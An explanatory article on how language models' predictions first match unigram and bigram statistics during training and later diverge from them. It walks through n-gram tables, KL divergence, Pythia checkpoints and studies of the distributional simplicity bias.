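# How language models fit simple word statistics early in training and later move away from them

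## Background: word statistics, training checkpoints and probes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, given the words before it. In an example from the "Introduction" chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "so long and thanks for" might assign 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that". The large language models behind current chatbots are neural networks that make such predictions from thousands of preceding words. Older, simpler models use counts of how often each word occurs, or how often one word follows another. Researchers compare a network's predictions with those of count-based models during training to find out which patterns in the training text the network has learned, and when.

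### Tokens and tables of counts

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words are usually one token each, while rarer words are split into several. In the example that follows, every word is one token.

In the ten-word corpus "the cat saw the dog and the dog ran off", "the" occurs three times, "dog" twice, and the other five words once each. Dividing these counts by ten gives the unigram table. The table ignores context, so it gives "the" a probability of 30% even directly after another "the".

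The same corpus has nine pairs of neighbouring words. "The dog" occurs twice and seven other pairs occur once each. Three of the nine pairs begin with "the", two of them "the dog" and one "the cat", so after "the", "dog" has a predicted probability of two thirds and "cat" one third.

| Next word | Unigram table | Bigram table, after "the" |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.3 | 0 |
| dog | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| cat | 0.1 | 1/3 |
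| saw, and, ran, off | 0.1 each | 0 |

An n-gram is a run of n tokens (a unigram is one token, a bigram two, a trigram three), and an n-gram model predicts the next token from only the previous n−1 tokens. It estimates the next token's probability by dividing the count of the whole run by the count of the run without its last token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *N-gram Language Models* that these ratios are the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning that no other n-gram model with the same n makes the training text more probable. A bigram model is therefore the best possible predictor of its training corpus among models that use only the last token, which makes it a natural baseline for a network.

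Low-order statistics are the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, while higher-order statistics involve three or more tokens together. The distributional simplicity bias is the claim that networks trained by gradient descent learn low-order statistics before higher-order ones.

Tables built from real text have many empty cells. In a set of 9,332 restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use, "want" follows "i" 827 times out of 2,533, a probability of 0.33. Yet half of the 64 ordered pairs that can be formed from eight selected words never occur, even though Jurafsky and Martin chose those words because they go together. A plain table gives all the missing pairs a probability of zero, which is too low for pairs that are merely rare. Practitioners therefore often smooth the table by moving a little probability to pairs that don't occur in the corpus.

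We can also generate text from a table by starting with "the", drawing the next word at random from the row for "the", then drawing from the row for that word, and so on. The ten-word corpus could yield "the dog and the dog and the cat saw the dog ran off". Every pair of adjacent words in this text occurs in the corpus, but the text as a whole rambles. Text made this way is called n-gram-sampled text. It keeps the n-gram statistics of the corpus and is otherwise as random as possible. Ordinary text means text written by people and held out from training.

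### Surprisal, entropy and KL divergence

Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. After "the", the unigram table gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, for a surprisal of 2.32 bits, while the bigram table gives it two thirds, for a surprisal of 0.585 bits. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) averaged each word's surprisal over up to 512 occurrences and plotted that average against training steps as the word's learning curve.

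The cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal over a whole text. In the text "the dog ran", with only the second and third words to predict, the unigram table gives surprisals of 2.32 and 3.32 bits, for a loss of 2.82 bits per token. The bigram table gives 0.585 bits for "dog" and 1 bit for "ran", since "ran" follows "dog" in one case out of two, for a loss of 0.79 bits per token. A lower loss means better predictions, and training a network consists of lowering the loss.

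It cannot fall to zero on text with any randomness in it. Entropy is the loss that remains when the predicting distribution is exactly the true one. If "dog" really follows "the" two times in three and "cat" one time in three, the entropy is 2/3 × 0.585 + 1/3 × 1.585 = 0.92 bits, and no predictor does better on average. For a corpus of realistic size, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, give an entropy of 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram distribution and 2.04 for the bigram distribution. (They divide by bytes of text rather than by tokens. Other papers use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, equals 1.44 bits. Loss figures from different papers need a look at the unit first.)

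KL divergence is the gap between cross-entropy and entropy: the average extra bits from predicting with one distribution, Q, when another, P, is true. As a formula,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens x. Let P be the bigram prediction after "the" and Q the unigram table. The cross-entropy is 2/3 × 2.32 + 1/3 × 3.32 = 2.66 bits. Subtract the entropy of 0.92 and the divergence is 1.74 bits.

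If we swap the tables and treat the unigram table as the truth, a second "the" follows the first 30% of the time. The bigram table gives that event a probability of zero, so its surprisal is infinite, and so is the divergence. The divergence can also be asymmetric when no probability is zero. For two outcomes with P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.74 bits with P as the truth and 0.53 bits with Q as the truth.

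N-gram fit means how closely a network's predictions match those of an n-gram model, and studies measure it in different ways. A study may report KL divergence in one direction or the other, the correlation between the two sets of log-probabilities, or the network's loss on text sampled from the n-gram model. On text sampled from a bigram table, the network's expected loss equals the table's entropy plus the average KL divergence, with the table as the true distribution. That average is taken over the rambling contexts of sampled text, whereas the studies that describe a succession of n-gram stages on ordinary text average over contexts that people wrote. A network that uses long contexts can behave quite differently in the two settings.

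### What a transformer does with a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Four of its parts matter here.

The embedding is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up a token's row to turn it into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes the vector at each position, and each layer adds its result to that vector. Within a layer, attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text by computing a weighted mix of vectors from the current and earlier positions, with weights that depend on the contents of those vectors. It excludes later positions because they contain the tokens the model has to predict. The rest of the layer works on each position separately. An output matrix converts the vector from the last layer into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns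 the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.

Earlier tokens can affect the prediction only through attention. Without it, the output scores would depend only on the current token, and the network could at best reproduce a bigram table. If the scores did not depend on the current token either, it could at best reproduce the unigram table. Trigrams and anything that uses more context require attention, as does in-context learning, in which the model improves its predictions using patterns found earlier in the same input, with no change in its weights. In-context learning shows up as loss that falls from the start of the input towards its end.

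The weights are the numbers in all these matrices, and they start out random. Training adjusts them by gradient descent. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of text, computes the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. The loss contains no term for matching an n-gram table, so any resemblance between the network's predictions and such a table is a by-product of learning to predict ordinary text. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a given step. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can test the network as it was at each of those steps.

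### Probes

The comparisons above use only the network's predictions, while linear probes use the vectors inside it. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a label based on the sum. To build one for capitalisation, a researcher freezes the network, collects the vectors from one layer for many thousands of tokens, and marks each token as capitalised or not. The researcher then fits the probe's weights to part of this data and measures its accuracy on the rest. That accuracy is called the decodability of capitalisation from that layer by that kind of probe.

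Surface features are properties visible in the text without analysis, such as capitalisation, token identity, word length and sentence length. Many probing studies look for more abstract properties. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), for example, trained probes for seven properties, including part of speech, syntactic dependencies, sentiment and topic. The probes took a learned weighted mix of all layers as input.

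High accuracy shows that a probe can extract the information, but not that the network uses it. The probe has its own weights and learns from its own labelled examples. Even an untrained network gives different tokens different random vectors, so a probe can simply learn which vectors go with which labels. van der Wal and colleagues note this problem and guard against it by penalising complicated probes and comparing their results with probes on the network at step 0. These safeguards do not show whether the network uses the property, which may remain in the vectors as a leftover of the input without affecting any output score. To show use, a researcher has to intervene in the network by removing or altering the property, then check whether the predictions change.

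Low probe accuracy also needs careful interpretation. A linear probe misses information that a weighted sum cannot extract, and a probe on one layer misses information stored only in other layers. If accuracy falls from one checkpoint to the next, the network may have lost the information or may only have changed how or where it stores it.

### The Pythia models and their checkpoints

To study how a model's fit to word statistics changes during training, researchers need early checkpoints and the exact training text, in which they can count n-grams. Few developers release either. EleutherAI, a group that publishes its models and data openly, built the Pythia suite for this kind of research. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes the original eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (a parameter is one trained number, here a weight). EleutherAI later added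 models of 14 million and 31 million parameters, the smaller one at the request of interpretability researchers.

The standard Pythia models were all trained on the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of English text from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, subtitles and computer code. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and training ran for 143,000 steps, about 300 billion tokens in all. Models of every size used the same data in the same order. A second set was trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* model card, the address for the standard 14-million-parameter model held the deduplicated variant until 27 February 2026, so anyone who downloaded it before then got a model trained on slightly different text from the standard one.

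The embedding and output matrices hold about 92% of the parameters in the 14-million-parameter model but only about 4% in the 12-billion-parameter model, according to EleutherAI's parameter counts. The small model uses 128 numbers to represent each token at each layer, while the large model uses 5,120. A bigram table for the vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens would need about 2.5 billion entries, so the small model can hold such a table only in heavily compressed form.

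With only one training run per model size, a bump in a curve could be a quirk of that run. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore did nine more runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, changing the random starting weights and which texts went into each batch.

Each run has 154 checkpoints, according to both Biderman and colleagues and the model card: one at step 0, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. The early checkpoints come at each doubling of training, which still leaves wide gaps. If a curve has a single dip and its lowest measured value is at step 256, the true minimum could be anywhere between steps 128 and 512. The uncertainty is greater around step 1,000. A peak measured there could be anywhere between steps 512 and 2,000, a span of about 3.1 billion tokens, and two changes that both first appear at step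 1,000 cannot be put in order. The additional runs do not help, because their checkpoints have the same spacing. Later in training, a thousand steps is a small fraction of the training already done, so changes can be dated reasonably precisely.

Early in training, a language model's predictions come to resemble those of a unigram table, and soon afterwards those of a bigram table. With further training, the predictions move away from both, while the loss on ordinary text keeps falling. For a time, the model gets worse at predicting text sampled from those tables.

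## The view that networks learn statistics in order of complexity

The most general explanation for this sequence is the distributional simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simpler statistics before more complex ones. Its supporters expect this bias in networks trained on any kind of data, and so see a language model's early resemblance to a unigram or bigram table as one example of it. The later decline also follows from the bias, because a network whose predictions have come to depend on patterns among three or more tokens should do worse on text that lacks those patterns.

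The view has wide support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, states it as a general finding. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, calls it a promising foundation for a scientific theory, but allows that networks may simply learn the most frequent patterns first.

### A neuron simple enough to solve

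The idea comes from work on classification. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, conjectured that a network trained to sort inputs into classes tells the classes apart by statistics of higher and higher order as training proceeds. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, meaning gradient descent on random batches of data.)

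A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The first-order statistics of a set of images are the means of these numbers. The second-order statistics are covariances, which measure how strongly two pixels brighten and darken together. Third- and fourth-order statistics involve three or four pixels at once. Means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, so it has no further structure at higher orders.

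Refinetti and colleagues began with a single neuron, whose training they could analyse with algebra. The neuron multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results into a sum λ, and passes λ through an S-shaped function. It had to separate two classes of points. Two of the input numbers placed a point inside one of two rectangles, one per class, and the rest were noise. A straight line can separate the rectangles without error.

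Each training step changes the weights by an amount that depends on λ, a weighted sum of the inputs. Refinetti and colleagues wrote that amount as a series in powers of λ and worked out where the weights would go if only the first few terms were kept. Each extra power of λ multiplies in another factor of the input, so each successive term depends on input statistics of the next order.

If the series stops before the first power, the weights point along m, the mean of one class minus the mean of the other. If it includes the first power, they settle along C⁻¹m, where C is the within-class covariance matrix. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier that gives less weight to directions in which the points of each class vary a lot. The second power adds no new statistical information, but the third brings in fourth-order statistics, which turn the dividing line towards the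 perfect one.

In simulations, the neuron's weights lined up first with m, then with the discriminant, and then moved towards the perfect classifier. The dividing line stayed straight throughout, so the neuron never learned a more complicated function. It found a better line because its weights came to depend on more of the data's structure. Older accounts of simplicity bias concern the complexity of the function a network learns, whereas this one concerns which features of the data influence the network.

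Refinetti and colleagues also trained copies of the neuron on imitations of the data and tested them on the real rectangles. One imitation matched only the class means of the real data, and another matched both the means and the covariances. All the neurons made the same number of errors at first. The neuron trained on means alone was the first to make more errors than the neuron trained on the real data, while the one trained on means and covariances matched it a little longer.

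### Image networks trained on imitations

The comparison with imitation data extends to deeper networks, though the algebra does not extend even to one with two layers. Refinetti and colleagues applied the comparison to CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. They built three imitations, which they call clones. The crudest consists of samples from ten Gaussians, one for each class, with that class's means and covariances. These samples look like coloured noise. The second clone comes from image-generating networks, one trained on each class, and the third from a more powerful image generator, a diffusion model.

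They then trained the same network, ResNet18, from the same starting weights on the real photographs and on each clone, and tested every version on real photographs. For about 50 steps, the network trained on Gaussian noise was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs, so the photographs' higher-order structure made no measurable difference to accuracy during those steps. The network trained on the second clone kept up with the one trained on real photographs for about 1,000 steps, and the network trained on the third did so for about 2,000. Four other designs, from a plain two-layer network to a transformer for images, showed the same order.

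Refinetti and colleagues tested whether the order comes from the random starting weights. When a layer adds up many inputs with random weights, the sums are close to Gaussian whatever the inputs look like, so a fresh network might respond mainly to means and covariances because of how it starts. The test used a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, so its weights were large and strongly correlated. This network learned faster, but in the same order.

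The image evidence is strongest for the step from second-order statistics to all higher orders. An ideal next clone would match the photographs up to the third order and have no structure beyond it, but a mathematical theorem rules out such distributions. The structure either stops at the second order or continues without end. The second and third clones are therefore increasingly realistic imitations that don't correspond to exact orders. Networks trained on these two clones also behaved alike for longer than one would expect if all third-order statistics mattered, since the clones surely differ in some of them. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only some higher-order statistics affect learning at that stage.

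The pattern also appears outside classification. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a network to remove noise from CIFAR10 images, which is how diffusion models learn to generate pictures. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, the network did equally well on real images and on Gaussian samples with the same means and covariances. After that, it did better on the real images, while its performance on the Gaussian samples stopped improving. In a simplified model, they proved that higher-order statistics can require far more training samples than pairwise ones.

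### Expanding the loss in moments

Belrose and colleagues reversed the experiment by training networks on real data and testing them on artificial data. This approach suits language models because researchers can test existing checkpoints instead of training new models.

They motivate the bias with a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth function near a point using its derivatives there. For a single input number x with mean μ, the average loss is

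E[L(x)] = L(μ) + (1/2) L″(μ) E[(x−μ)²] + (1/6) L‴(μ) E[(x−μ)³] + …

Here L(x) is the loss on input x, the primes mark derivatives, and E is the average over the data. The averages on the right are the moments of the data. The second moment is the variance, the third measures lopsidedness, and so on. The formula has no first-power term because deviations from the mean average to zero. With many inputs, the formula has the same form, but the moments also include averages of products of different inputs, such as covariances.

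If the first few terms account for nearly all of the loss, then only low-order statistics can affect it. Belrose and colleagues give reasons to expect this at the start of training. The factors in front of the terms shrink fast (1/2, 1/6, 1/24, 1/120). If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, products of many inputs also tend to be smaller than products of few. Higher orders have more possible products, but Belrose and colleagues expect the smaller size of each product to roughly offset this if the inputs are independent. Training then changes the derivatives so that they line up with the moments of the data, and the higher terms grow. They write that it "seems natural to suppose" that the second-order term becomes important before the third, and the third before the fourth.

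That last step is a supposition, and the others rest on assumptions. The series has to converge, which requires a smooth loss. Many networks contain functions with sharp corners, but smooth functions can approximate these as closely as needed. The derivatives of an untrained network must also be reasonably well behaved. Another assumption is that parts of the input are independent, but neighbouring pixels and words are strongly dependent. Belrose and colleagues therefore use the expansion as motivation and rely on experiments for evidence.

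### Grafting and deleting statistics

The experiments test two predictions about a network that uses only the low-order statistics of its input. If researchers give images of one class the low-order statistics of another (grafting), the network should assign them to the other class. If they remove all higher-order structure from the images (deleting), the network should do no worse.

For grafting, Belrose and colleagues edited photographs to match the statistics of a target class while changing the pixels as little as possible. The simplest version adjusts only how often each pixel takes each brightness. A photograph of a Pekinese adjusted this way to match goldfish still plainly shows a dog, with slightly redder fur and darker grass. A stronger edit also matches the covariances.

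Each network's score was how often it chose the target class. With ten classes, random guessing gives 10%, and a network that ignored the edit would score far lower because it would keep choosing the original class. On CIFAR10, all the networks rose well above 10%. After 1,024 training steps, one network design (ConvNeXt) reached the highest score, over 40%, on images with edited means and covariances. With more training, the networks went back to classifying the images by what they show.

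Belrose and colleagues removed higher-order structure by generating images that keep the low-order statistics of real images but are otherwise as random as possible. Gaussian samples do this for means and covariances, but they can contain brightness values that no real image has, which a network might react to. The team therefore made a second set with all values inside the permitted range. They also made images by drawing every pixel independently, which preserves almost nothing beyond first-order statistics.

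Accuracy on the independent-pixel images peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images with the right covariances. On some datasets, some networks briefly classified the independent-pixel images more accurately than real photographs. Accuracy on the artificial images later fell, often to below 10%.

Two datasets behaved differently. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, accuracy fell very little. Digits generated from means and covariances alone are easy to recognise, so a network that has learned higher-order statistics can still classify them. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, no network ever did better than chance on first-order images. Belrose and colleagues suspect this is because the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary so much that average brightness is little help in identifying the digit. If so, the order of learning applies only to statistics that help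 with the task.

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) found the same rise and fall using another kind of edit. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In textures, whose statistics are about the same everywhere in the image, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases carry the higher-order structure. Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to tell cotton from lace and tested it on patches with the phases swapped between the two materials. Early in training the swap made no difference, but later it reduced performance. Goldt co-authored every image study described here except the one by Belrose and colleagues, which is therefore the main check from a separate group.

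### Word frequencies as moments

Text has no numerical values like pixel brightness, so it is not obvious what its means and covariances would be. Belrose and colleagues prove that if each token is written as a one-hot vector, the moments of those vectors are n-gram frequencies.

Their example has a vocabulary of two words, "apple" and "pear". One-hot encoding represents "apple" as (1, 0) and "pear" as (0, 1), so joining the three vectors for "apple apple pear" gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1). Each number indicates whether a particular word is in a particular position. The second number is 1 if the first word is "pear", and the fifth is 1 if the third word is "apple". The product of these two numbers is 1 only if both conditions are true, so its average over many texts is the share of texts with "pear" first and "apple" third.

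With made-up shares for three texts, the calculation runs as follows.

| Text | Share of all texts | Vector | Second number × fifth number |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple apple pear | 1/2 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| pear apple apple | 1/4 | (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| pear pear apple | 1/4 | (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 × 1 = 1 |

The average product is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. "Pear" comes first in half the texts and "apple" comes third in half, so if the two were independent, they would occur together in only a quarter. Their covariance is the difference, 1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4. The same reasoning works for any number of words at any positions. Single-word frequencies are first-order moments, pair frequencies are second-order moments, and so on. Each number is 0 or 1, so raising it to a higher power doesn't change it.

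A language model's embedding matrix linearly maps each token's one-hot vector to its embedding. A second theorem shows that if two collections of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to some order, their embeddings have the same moments up to that order. A network whose loss depended only on first- and second-order moments therefore could not distinguish ordinary text from artificial text with the same word and pair frequencies.

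The theorem allows text to be described in terms of means and covariances, but it does not strengthen the argument from the Taylor series. That argument relies partly on higher moments being smaller, yet the theorem implies that all powers of a single entry of a one-hot vector have the same average. The mean of the one-hot vectors is also a blend of the whole vocabulary, and no actual token lies close to it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether language models follow the predicted order.

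The theorem and the experiments also define n-grams differently. In the theorem, the words of an n-gram can stand at any positions, so "and" followed two places later by "dog" counts as a pair. The experiments use only adjacent tokens, because tables for all the other combinations would take too much memory. In the ten-word corpus, "the cat saw the dog and the dog ran off", the word two places after "and" is always "dog". In text sampled from a bigram table, "and" is followed by "the" and then, one time in three, by "cat", so the frequency of this pair is wrong. Such text therefore lacks some second-order statistics as well as the higher-order ones. If a network does worse on it, the network may have learned triples of words or only pairs that are further apart.

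### The Pythia models on sampled text

For the main language experiment, Belrose and colleagues counted single tokens and adjacent pairs across the whole Pile. They generated 4,096 sequences of 2,049 tokens from each set of counts and measured the loss on these sequences for checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They did the same for trigrams and 4-grams, which they counted in only part of the Pile.

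The lowest possible losses on the two kinds of text are their entropies, 2.89 bits per byte for unigram text and 2.04 for bigram text. A network that had learned only word frequencies would score about 2.89 on both, because words appear at nearly the same frequencies in each. By learning which words follow which, the network could lower its loss on bigram text by up to 0.85 bits per byte, but these predictions would raise its loss on unigram text. For example, "the" rarely follows "the" in English, but in unigram text it is as likely to follow "the" as any other word.

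In every model, the loss on both kinds of text first fell steeply, reaching a minimum between steps 2^6 and 2^8 (64 and 256), after about 130 to 540 million tokens of training. It then rose until about step 2^10, though by less than it had fallen, before falling again. The exact step of this peak is uncertain because the checkpoints are far apart. The minimum came earlier for unigram text than for bigram text, as the distributional simplicity bias predicts. The minimum loss was also higher for unigram text, but this is weaker evidence for the bias because unigram text has higher entropy.

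The entropy of the sampled text is fixed, so the rise in loss is entirely a rise in KL divergence, with the n-gram table as the true distribution. The network's predictions therefore moved away from the table's on sampled contexts.

The loss on trigram and 4-gram text never rose. The trigram loss levelled off around the time the unigram and bigram losses were rising, which Belrose and colleagues take as a possible weaker form of the same effect. The effect should weaken with order, since text that preserves longer runs of words is more like ordinary text.

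Belrose and colleagues checked two other possible causes, the first of which was chance in a particular training run. The models with 14, 70 and 160 million parameters each had ten runs with different random seeds, and the 410-million-parameter model had five (the plot captions give nine and four). The curves hardly differed between runs.

The second was the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Training usually begins with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero, and that climb could cause a bump early in training. Belrose and colleagues trained new versions of the 14- and 70-million-parameter models with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, a tenth of the run. By step 1,024 these models were only about 7% of the way through the warm-up. The longer warm-up did not consistently change the overall shape of the curves. Neither check covers the billion-parameter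 models. The evidence for those comes from one run per size, but their curves have the same early shape.

### The second fall in loss

None of the image networks showed a second fall. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall in language models to in-context learning, which plays no part in image classification. A long stretch of unigram text gives plenty of evidence that neighbouring words are unrelated. A network that can adapt its predictions to the text so far could use that evidence to return to predicting words by frequency, at least for the rest of the sequence.

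Belrose and colleagues tested this on the 12-billion-parameter model at six checkpoints by averaging the loss at each position in the sequence. The loss was the same at all positions at the early checkpoints, but at later checkpoints it declined slowly along the sequence, which is the usual sign of in-context learning.

The later checkpoints also showed a short rise in loss over the first few tokens. Belrose and colleagues explain that the first token of unigram text looks like the first token of ordinary text, and the first two tokens of bigram text look like an ordinary pair, so the text becomes abnormal only after that. This supports the idea that the later checkpoints do poorly on sampled text because they use longer contexts.

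In-context learning seems to appear at about the same point in training as the second fall, which Belrose and colleagues call correlational evidence. They did not test whether the second fall would disappear if the network could not use earlier tokens. The timing also matches unigram text better than bigram text. On unigram text, some decline in loss along the sequence is visible by step 1,000, close to the peak in the loss, and more appears after step 8,000. On bigram text, this decline appears only after step 8,000, although the loss on such text had been falling since about step 1,000 of training. In the interval, in-context learning could have been too slight to show up in the plots, or the network could have improved on bigram text in some other way.

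Late in training, the smaller models, unlike the larger ones, appeared to show rising loss on the sampled text. Belrose and colleagues speculate that all the models learn low-order n-gram statistics early on and that more sophisticated features later displace these statistics. They compare this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what a network had learned before. They suggest that larger models retain more of the early statistics because they have more capacity.

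The conjecture fits the curves, but the experiment did not look for the early statistics inside the models, and a worse loss does not by itself show that a network has lost anything it had learned. The size effect also goes the other way on a different measure. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that the predictions of smaller models stay more correlated with those of low-order n-gram models.

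### Interactions among many words

Counting runs of adjacent tokens in a table becomes impractical beyond three or four tokens, because the number of possible runs grows so quickly. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to study higher-order statistics. Most of its experiments use masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. BERT is the best-known example.

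They define order by how many words interact, and the words can again be anywhere in the sentence. At order two, each visible word raises or lowers the score of each candidate for the hidden word by a fixed amount, whatever the other visible words are. At order three, a pair of visible words can also have an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. For instance, "hot" and "dog" together can favour "mustard" far more than they would separately.

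Rende and colleagues built a special transformer to make imitation text limited to a given order. It uses factored attention, in which the weights depend only on the words' positions. One such layer adds up a contribution from each visible word, so it can represent interactions only up to order two.

The special transformer can represent higher-order interactions because it squares its numbers between layers. The square of a sum contains products of pairs of its terms, so a two-layer model can represent the joint effect of two visible words on the hidden one, which is an interaction of order three. Each additional layer doubles the number of visible words that can act jointly, so a model with n layers can represent interactions up to order 2^(n−1) + 1.

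Rende and colleagues checked the formula on artificial sequences in which the tokens interact four at a time. A one-layer model reached the best possible loss for order two, and a two-layer model reached the best possible loss for order three. A three-layer model learned the full structure, but its loss plateaued first at the best value for order two and then at the best value for order three. In this controlled setting, the stages clearly followed the order the theory predicts.

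For real text, Rende and colleagues trained transformers with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The design of these transformers limits the order of the statistics they can learn. They then used each one to rewrite 620 stories from the test set. The procedure hides one word at a time, proposes a replacement using the trained model, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that moves the text towards the model's distribution. The rewritten stories after 20 passes are called a clone. The two-layer clone contains passages such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". The researchers also made a clone with a standard BERT-like model, which has no built-in limit on order, and its sentences read much more naturally.

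They then trained a new BERT-like model on the original stories and measured its loss on each clone throughout training. The loss curves overlapped until about step 6,000, even during a phase of rapid improvement, and then levelled off one after another.

| Clone of TinyStories | Highest order of interaction | Loss of the BERT-like model on the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 3 | little change after step 10,000 |
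| Four layers | 9 | levels off at about step 30,000 |
| Six layers | 33 | still falling at the end of training |
| Standard BERT-like model | no set limit | still falling at the end of training |

An experiment on Wikipedia articles showed the same order. The curves stayed close together for about 20 passes through the data, and the low-order curves levelled off after about 60. Rende and colleagues also trained a small GPT-style model, which predicts the next word as Pythia does. Its loss on the low-order clones stopped improving within 500 steps, while its loss on the higher-order clones kept falling.

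None of these curves rises again after its low point, whereas some of the Pythia curves did. The two findings are compatible because even the simplest TinyStories clone includes interactions among three words. Belrose and colleagues saw a rise only for unigram and bigram text, and their trigram curve levelled off much as these do. Rende and colleagues did not test the model on a clone limited to two-word interactions, where a rise would be most likely.

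The clones may also keep some correlations that the sampling procedure was meant to remove, which Rende and colleagues name as the main limitation of their method. Each clone starts as a real story and changes one word at a time, so traces of the original could remain after 20 passes. The researchers found nearly the same loss on clones after 20 and 70 passes, which makes large traces unlikely. Smaller traces would make the low-order clones slightly more like real stories, which could hide a small rise in loss.

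## The view that models pass through n-gram stages and then refine them

A second account comes from comparing a network's predictions with those of several n-gram models on the same ordinary text, at many checkpoints. On this account, the network's predictions first match those of a unigram model, then a bigram model, then a trigram model and so on. After that, training mostly adjusts the predictions for tokens to which an n-gram model gives a low probability, using more context than any n-gram table can hold. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) describes this as early n-gram learning followed by gradual refinement of this "tail" of unlikely tokens.

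The account describes what language models do but doesn't explain why. It fits well with the distributional simplicity bias, but it could be true of language models even if image networks learned in a different order.

The idea is older than transformers. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, compared n-gram models with LSTMs that predict text one character at a time. (An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads its input in order and carries a running summary forward instead of looking back with attention, as a transformer does.) They traced the LSTMs' advantage to long-range structure in the text and found individual cells that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Chang and colleagues cite this work as an early observation of the n-gram progression in recurrent networks.

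### From word frequencies to word pairs

Chang and Bergen trained two LSTMs and two transformers on the same mix of books and Wikipedia articles for a million steps each. One network of each kind predicted the next word from the words before it, and the other predicted a hidden word from the words on both sides. The networks had between 37 and 109 million parameters.

Every word's learning curve began at chance, which is a surprisal of 14.9 bits for a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Many curves then moved towards the surprisal that a unigram table would give. This was an improvement for common words, but the LSTM's curve for "lollipop" also moved towards its unigram value, which was worse than chance. The unigram value is worse than chance for any word that makes up less than one in 30,000 tokens. A word that occurs once in a million tokens, for example, has a unigram surprisal of 19.9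 bits, 5 bits worse than chance. The network still improves on average, because it shifts probability from rare words to words that occur thousands of times more often.

Chang and Bergen then compared whole distributions, using KL divergence with the n-gram table as the true distribution. In all four networks, the divergence from the unigram table fell to a minimum and then rose. The effect was strongest in the LSTMs. The divergence from the bigram table also fell and then rose, but it reached its minimum later.

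Most of the first drop in bigram divergence comes from learning word frequencies rather than word pairs. In the networks' data, the average divergence between the bigram and unigram tables is 3.86 bits for left-to-right prediction. A network that has learned only word frequencies is therefore about 3.86 bits from the bigram table, much closer than a network that guesses at random. Likewise, in the ten-word corpus, a network that gives all seven words equal probability after "the" is 1.89 bits from the bigram table, while one that has learned only frequencies is 1.74 bits away. The evidence for a bigram stage is therefore the later part of the drop, when the networks continued to approach the bigram table while moving away from the unigram table.

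Chang and Bergen say that the networks "overfitted" to unigram and then bigram probabilities. Here, the word means that the networks' predictions resemble these probabilities more closely than they do later in training, while the loss on held-out text keeps falling. Overfitting usually means that a network does well on its training text and badly on new text.

They also argue that the later rise in unigram divergence shows that the early fit is more than a by-product of better prediction. The rise alone can't show this, because it can also occur in a network that never goes through a frequency stage. Suppose a language has two words, one making up 90% of the text and the other 10%. The network starts by giving each word 50% in every context, and training steadily raises the probability of the correct word toward 100%. The network's average divergence from the unigram table first falls, from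 0.53 bits to 0.21 bits when the correct word gets 82%, because the correct word is usually the common one. The divergence then grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%.

The "lollipop" curve is better evidence that Chang and Bergen's networks learned word frequencies first. The networks made some rare words less probable than chance before making them more probable, whereas the rare word's surprisal in the two-word example only falls.

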